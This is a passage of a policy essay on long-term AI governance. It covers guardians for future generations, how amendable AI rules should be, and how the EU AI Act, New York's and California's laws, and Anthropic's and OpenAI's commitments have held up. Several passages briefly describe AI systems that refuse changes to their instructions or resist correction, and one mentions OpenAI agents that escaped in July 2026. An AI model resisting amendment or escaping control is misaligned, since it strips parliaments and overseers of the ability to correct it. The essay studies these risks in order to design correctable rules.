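One proposal would first create research institutes inside government to report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. The institutes would set their own agendas, professional associations might choose the researchers, and legislators might have to read and answer the reports. The proposal's main precedent is the American Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. The survey shows that readers valued the reports, which is weaker evidence of the office's value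 than better decisions would be. Congress closed the office despite its reputation.

Another option is a futures assembly, in which citizens chosen by lot would advise the government on behalf of future generations. John and MacAskill suggest 50 to 250 members, serving full-time for about two years on a salary like a legislator's. They would need no campaign money and face no re-election. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 100 members, led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it influenced the country's climate plan. However, its members were deliberating on behalf of people alive today. In laboratory experiments, groups with a spokesperson for later generations sometimes chose more sustainably, which suggests that an explicit mandate to represent those generations could help.

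Larger randomly chosen assemblies tend to reflect the public better. If 55% of people hold a view, it will be in the minority in about a fifth of randomly chosen assemblies of 50, but in only about one in 20 assemblies of 250. A small assembly could therefore, by chance, recommend the opposite of what a larger one would have.

John and MacAskill's third proposal is to require a posterity impact statement for any bill whose significant effects would last longer than two to four years. The assessment would give future wellbeing the same weight as present wellbeing and have no end date. Publishing the statement might be enough to embarrass politicians into changing a harmful bill. John and MacAskill also consider making legislators pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A 2020 House of Lords bill would have required British public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead, but it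 did not become law.

Impact statements share the weaknesses of the environmental assessments on which John and MacAskill model them. Opponents of building projects often use those assessments to delay construction, and effects a century away are much harder to estimate than damage to a river. Having an independent institute write the statements would keep politicians from slanting them, but it would not make the distant effects of an AI law predictable. Statements would require less guesswork if they were shorter and covered only which effects would be irreversible and who could still change course later.

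Finally, John and MacAskill imagine an upper house of parliament that would represent only future generations. Both houses would have to pass every law, and a constitution would protect the rights of present and future people. Members would be chosen by lot, mostly from the public but perhaps with some experts. They would agree on measurable long-term targets with an independent body and then pursue them. Decades later, officials would set the members' pensions according to how well the members had met those targets. In another version, the upper house sitting at that time would set the pensions, knowing that a later house would judge it in turn.

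The pensions are an ingenious answer to the lack of accountability, but the incentive may be weak. If good decisions would earn a member an extra $1 million in 30 years, that reward is worth $412,000 today at a discount rate of 3%. If the promise were no more durable than a typical national constitution, it would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving 30 years, which reduces the value to about $137,000. A company that wanted a favourable vote on AI could offer more money sooner. The scheme also adds nothing in the worst case, human extinction, because no pensions would be paid.

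### Whether guardians are compatible with democracy

Sólyom compared the Hungarian ombudsman to a child's legal guardian, who also acts for someone unable to defend their own rights. The comparison helps explain why representation without consent can be legitimate, but a guardian is easier to hold to account. A court can check how the child is doing, and the child may complain after growing up. People living in 2200 cannot remove a bad representative today, as voters can, and that representative will be dead by the time they could complain.

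Democracies already give power to judges and auditors whom voters cannot remove. These officials answer for how they do the job through published reasons, appeals and dismissal for misconduct. A guardian for future generations could work under the same rules. The guardian could also publish forecasts of what a policy would do within five years, so that parliament could see how often the forecasts came true. This would hold the guardian accountable for honesty and competence, though not to future generations themselves.

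A harder problem is that nobody knows what future people will want, so guardians may substitute their own views. Environmentalists pressed for the Hungarian office, and it concentrated on the environment. A guardian who admired technology might argue just as sincerely that later generations would want AI as fast as possible because it would make them rich. A guardian's view on whether AI systems themselves should count among future generations could depend entirely on their own philosophy.

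One reply is to limit the guardian's mandate to protecting what almost any future people would want. Krajnyák cites the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss, who argued that each generation should pass on its range of options, a comparable quality of life and comparable access to natural resources. A duty to preserve options leaves less room for the guardian's personal tastes than a duty to promote wellbeing. The guardian would check whether parliament could later take back control of an AI system, and leave open what parliament should do with it. The guardian would still need some judgement, because delay can also close off options.

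The last objection is about power. If the estimate of 10^14 future people is right, everyone alive today makes up about 0.008% of all present and future people. Nobody proposes to divide votes in those proportions, which would end self-government for the living. Any smaller share for the future is a political choice that cannot be settled by counting people. John and MacAskill's upper house would give unelected representatives of future generations half of the legislature and a veto over all legislation.

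They reply that the lower house could also block the upper house, and that constitutional rights would protect both sides. This prevents either house from passing oppressive laws, but the guardians could still block a law that present people urgently need. Britain's House of Lords is a milder model, since it can delay most bills for only about a year before the elected house prevails. Advisory bodies avoid the problem almost entirely, because elected politicians still make every decision.

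Giving the guardian too much power could also weaken support for long-term policies. People who suspect that their government favours strangers over them may trust it less, and distrust is one reason voters reject such policies. For irreversible decisions about AI, the best compromise seems to be a power to delay, with a time limit and a way for parliament to override it. This lets the guardian force an investigation but leaves the final choice with people whom voters can remove.

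In the case of the cabinet that may hand its tax and welfare offices to AI systems, a guardian's office could be useful even if a later government closed it after five years. On the earlier figures, the choice between instructions that parliament can amend and instructions that the system can refuse to change matters for about 167 years. Suppose the guardian examines the contract, finds the clause that lets the system refuse changes, and forces a public debate about it. If this raises the chance that ministers choose the amendable version from 50% to 60%, the expected gain is about 17 years under that version, more than three times as long as the guardian's office lasted.

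## How to write AI rules that last and can still be corrected

A guardian who persuades ministers to keep an AI system's instructions amendable cannot control how later parliaments amend them. A rule that is easy to change may be dropped the first time it becomes inconvenient, but one that is hard to change may preserve a mistake for decades. Whoever drafts a rule on AI has to choose between these risks before knowing whether the rule is good.

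Whether a rule should be easy or hard to amend depends partly on how likely it is to be bad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that under an easy procedure politicians have a 10% chance each year of dropping a good rule and a 50% chance of correcting a bad one, while under a hard procedure the chances are 1% and 5%. Over ten years, a good rule stays in force for an average of 6.5 years under the easy procedure and 9.6 under the hard one, while a bad rule stays in force for 2 years under the easy procedure and 8 under the hard one. If a bad rule does as much harm each year as a good one does good, the hard procedure is better only when the chance that the rule is bad is below about a third. The hard procedure may therefore suit a general principle, such as that people must be able to switch a system off, but probably not a list of technical thresholds for AI.

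### Seven instruments, from loosest to tightest

A review clause requires officials to study a rule at set intervals and report on it. Such clauses are common in EU law and make the review a legal duty, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review clauses in EU legislation* (2024). But legislators are free to ignore the report.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire. Renewal can become a formality. After the attacks of 2001, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A useful law can also lapse by accident. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired as the government shut down in the autumn of 2025, and Congress revived it only in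 November. A law with a 90% chance of renewal every five years has a 66% chance of getting through four renewals. Sunset clauses therefore suit restrictions that may prove unnecessary, such as a temporary ban on AI in one sector, better than safeguards that people will always need.

Legislators can also set a rule's aim and let an agency decide the details. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, illustrates the advantage with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The figures are not quite comparable, because DeepSeek's excludes earlier experiments, but they show how quickly a number in a statute can become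 outdated. An agency could have updated the threshold without a new bill. However, agencies can be slow or too influenced by the industry they oversee, and courts may rule that legislators gave them too much power.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or danger appears. People find it easier to agree to a sacrifice they may never have to make. The promise is weak if its condition is vague, or if whoever made it also judges whether the condition has been met. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The example it gave of a trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which OpenAI itself would estimate. If a company tests for a dangerous capability every six months and needs two months to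 install safeguards, the capability could exist for eight months without them. The condition should therefore refer to a warning sign that normally appears at least eight months before the capability does.

Most treaties let a country leave after giving notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, about two weeks after ordering international inspectors out, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Notice helps only if other countries can respond in time, and at the rate in Gan's model, a laboratory's computing power would grow by about 40% in three months. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, better combines firmness with easy correction. If its members cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds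 every member without new ratification.

An ordinary majority cannot change a rule entrenched in a constitution. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban only in 1933, long after smuggling had shown how badly it worked. But entrenched rules can still change quickly under pressure. Germany wrote a strict limit on government borrowing into its constitution in 2009, then loosened it for defence spending within a few weeks in March 2025, because two-thirds of both chambers agreed.

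The rule most worth entrenching is one that protects people's ability to change other rules. A constitution could guarantee that parliament can always replace the instructions of any AI system that exercises public power. The cabinet considering AI for its tax and welfare offices could then not choose the system that blocks amendments, but every later parliament could still decide what the instructions should be. Officials would have to practise making changes, because the guarantee would be useless if nobody knew how to make them.

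The most binding kind of rule would be an agreement enforced by AI systems, which might in principle preserve a constitution indefinitely. If the text contained a mistake, people might not discover that they could no longer correct it until the systems refused to let them. Winter and Bullock discuss a much milder version, in which governments may use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Parliament could still change the law those systems followed.

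| Instrument | What happens if nobody acts | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | The rule stays as it is | Reports come late or keep asking for more evidence |
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Legislators renew it without debate |
| Delegated power | The agency's last version stays in force | Thresholds stay the same while the technology changes |
| If-then commitment | The promised measure never starts | Tests come late, or the wording of the condition changes |
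| Treaty with exit terms | Members stay bound | A member obstructs inspectors |
| Constitutional rule | The rule stays as it is | Governments find ways round its wording |
| Agreement enforced by AI | The rule stays and may resist change | A trial amendment fails |

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock think governments should mostly avoid binding restrictions on AI for now and build the ability to regulate it well later. They call this radical optionality, and it rests on four assumptions:

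- There is a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

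Winter and Bullock want companies to report safety information to the government and publish the less sensitive parts. They also want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more government testing of models, better security against theft and far better pay for public experts. Where governments do write rules, Winter and Bullock prefer if-then commitments and definitions that an agency can update. They oppose early federal bans on state AI laws. A 2025 proposal in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing most such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have struggled to undo the ban if the ban had proved a mistake.

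LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) argues that these measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. Its best evidence is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration abandoned. The essay says the rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The claim is easier to accept because the essay leaves out most of the safety measures that would hinder innovation, though LawAI conceded when announcing it that some do. The essay's security standards, for example, would be voluntary, so a company that found them expensive could ignore them. The small effect on innovation therefore comes partly from weak protection.

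Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost unlimited money on preparation, since even a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would justify the expense. But stakes that high could also justify losing some innovation. Winter and Bullock reply that AI's benefits may be as vast as its risks, and that authoritarian states would keep developing it anyway. Those are reasons to examine each restriction separately, but they don't show that the right amount of restriction today is close to none.

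The fourth assumption also creates a problem for the strategy. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years and the institutions take four years to build, AI has a 40% chance of arriving first. A well-informed government also needs legal authority to act. Winter and Bullock deliberately exclude broader emergency powers, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its critics. They point to the US Department of War, which in their view abused powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. This concern is serious, but excluding these powers could make a government act too late. In the earlier example of a company with a 2% monthly chance of taking an irreversible step, preparation that cut lawmaking from 40 months to 12 would lower the chance of acting too late from 55% to 22%. A regulator who already had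 the power to step in would lower it to 6%.

Some people think the time for preparation is already over. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty banning advanced AI now. Amodei, who once preferred disclosure laws for reasons much like Winter and Bullock's, now wants binding limits on the speed of development. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will no longer be enough once transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing. They don't explain how to recognise that moment, so a government could keep preparing indefinitely.

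An if-then commitment would close this gap. Legislators could decide now that binding limits will begin when outside evaluators find, for instance, that AI leads half of the research at any major developer. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI led more than a quarter of its own research, so the limits might begin soon after the law passed. Inspectors and secure reporting channels would be useful either way, because nobody can enforce a limit without measuring what it restricts.

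### Resilience instead of early restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the first assumption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise production around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and reject imminent superintelligence as a basis for policy.

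Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Governments would hire technical experts, collect reports of accidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI to find flaws in software. They oppose licences for developers and restrictions on open models because, they argue, these would concentrate AI in a few companies and make society more vulnerable if one of them failed.

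Much of this list matches Winter and Bullock's, so a government could start on it without settling when transformative AI will arrive. The dispute over timing still matters for stronger measures. The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become so capable that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe no longer matter. Progress in 2026 supports the project's view of how fast AI can contribute to AI research. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI will spread in hospitals and ministries, which adopt new tools far more slowly than AI companies do.

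But whatever the date, resilience works only for harms that leave institutions able to recover, and an existential catastrophe by definition does not. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that speculative risks are a poor reason for policies that would do definite damage, such as concentrating power. This argument is persuasive against a permanent licensing system run by a few companies and officials, but much weaker against a narrow, temporary limit on a step that nobody could reverse.

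### How the first AI laws have held up

The EU's AI Act relies on several of the looser instruments. The European Commission's *Article 112*, the act's review clause, requires officials to check every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and to carry out broader evaluations in 2028, 2029 and 2031. The act also involves 39 pieces of secondary legislation, including guidelines and codes of practice, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu.

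The first yearly review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out in May 2026, almost 22 months after the act took effect. Officials had sorted through 3,791 reported AI incidents, the latest from May 2025, so even the newest was a year old. Most of the member states they consulted saw no need for changes. The Commission thought a fuller evaluation would be premature, because many of the rules did not yet apply. It did find one likely gap, AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

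The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission had proposed an if-then rule, under which most high-risk duties would begin six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before the original deadline, moved the rules for uses such as hiring and policing to December 2027. It moved the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

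The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release presented the changes as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that legislators delayed the rules without fixing them. Others might object that legislators weakened the act. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, so the delay will exempt more systems. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. If the cabinet with the tax and welfare offices governed an EU country, it could install a high-risk system in 2027 and have three years to meet the rules, by which time many of its human staff might be gone. The delay also postpones the practical experience that later reviews need.

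The EU can evidently correct its AI law quickly when the harm is visible. The amendment took eight months from proposal to publication, compared with 39 for the original act. It gave companies relief they wanted, but it also banned the systems that make sexual images, starting in December 2026, after an outcry in January 2026 over pictures made with the chatbot Grok.

The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, kept their original dates. The Commission can change some of their thresholds by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. The Commission's power to do this lasts five years and, unlike a power with a sunset clause, renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can also revoke it at any time.

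The European Commission's *Article 93* comes closest to an emergency power. It lets officials request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these requests as requirements, and a company that ignores one risks a fine. But taking a model off the market does little about a system its developer runs only internally, such as the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026.

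New York weakened its law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 forbade companies to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's disclosure law. According to the EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), fines are now capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. From January 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers will also pay for the state's oversight, which should make it harder for a hostile government to cut its funding. Neither New York nor California gives officials a quick way to stop a dangerous model.

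### What companies can take back

Companies can change their promises faster than a parliament can change a law. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if rivals continued, arguing that less careful developers would then set the pace. Under its own rules, the change needed only board approval, after consultation with a trust that oversees the company. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it could loosen some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Both companies published the changes, and both had made their restraint depend on what rivals do, as one would expect in a race where slowing down alone means losing. Companies can tighten their rules just as quickly, and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop training its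 most capable models in September 2026.

Promises in a company's legal structure are harder to change. OpenAI began as a charity. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to the charity. In December 2024 it announced a plan that included ending the charity's control of the business. It abandoned that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the charity's assets.

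The restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 removed the cap on profits. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI agreed that directors would consider only its mission, not profit, when deciding safety questions, and that a committee of the foundation could stop a release. The two officials thus preserved the charity's control but not the cap. The foundation's control is less independent than it looks, because nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began.

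Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, has trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its board, up to a majority. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The description did not give the percentages required. Anyone judging the trust today would need to check the company's current charter for them, and for any changes made for the share offering.

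Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which puts more pressure on the trust but also makes changes easier to see. Outside shareholders may want faster releases, and so may employees whose savings are in the shares. But a listed American company generally has to announce a change to its charter within four business days. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over that balance only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would cost $20 billion, so the sale lets many more people challenge the directors in court. Judges usually give directors wide discretion, though.

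These protections would not catch a trust that stopped using its powers. If the trustees appointed directors who never questioned management, nobody would have broken a rule or filed a document.

| Commitment | Who can change it | By what vote | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | The company | Board approval | Anyone who compares the published versions |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | The boards of the foundation and the company | Board votes, under terms agreed with two attorneys general | The attorneys general |
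| Anthropic's trust | Shareholders, even without the trustees | A supermajority | Investors, if the charter changes |
| Start dates in the EU's AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Ordinary legislation | The public |
| EU thresholds for general-purpose models | The Commission | Its own decision, unless Parliament or Council objects | Parliament, Council and the public |

### An audit of one Californian rule

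SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers in California to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain whether and how the company assesses, mitigates and manages those risks, but the law sets no particular standards for the answers, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. A company can therefore weaken its own framework without anyone's permission. The state legislature can change the law with a majority in each house and the governor's signature, and Congress could override it with a national law.

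Outsiders would notice most changes, because a company that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Quiet violations are harder to detect. The law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but Winter and Bullock note that it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

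If nobody updates the law, it will stay in force but may cover less and less of the frontier. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with revenues above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that took 3 × 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take 10^26 a year later, and a new developer could soon reach it without coming under the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The department can only recommend changes, so each correction needs a new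 bill.

Two amendments would help. The legislature could let the department update the threshold unless either house objected within 90 days, much as the EU does for general-purpose models. It could also require companies to publish changes to their frameworks 30 days before they take effect instead of up to 30 days afterwards. A company could still abandon a promise, but employees, investors and legislators would have a month to object first.
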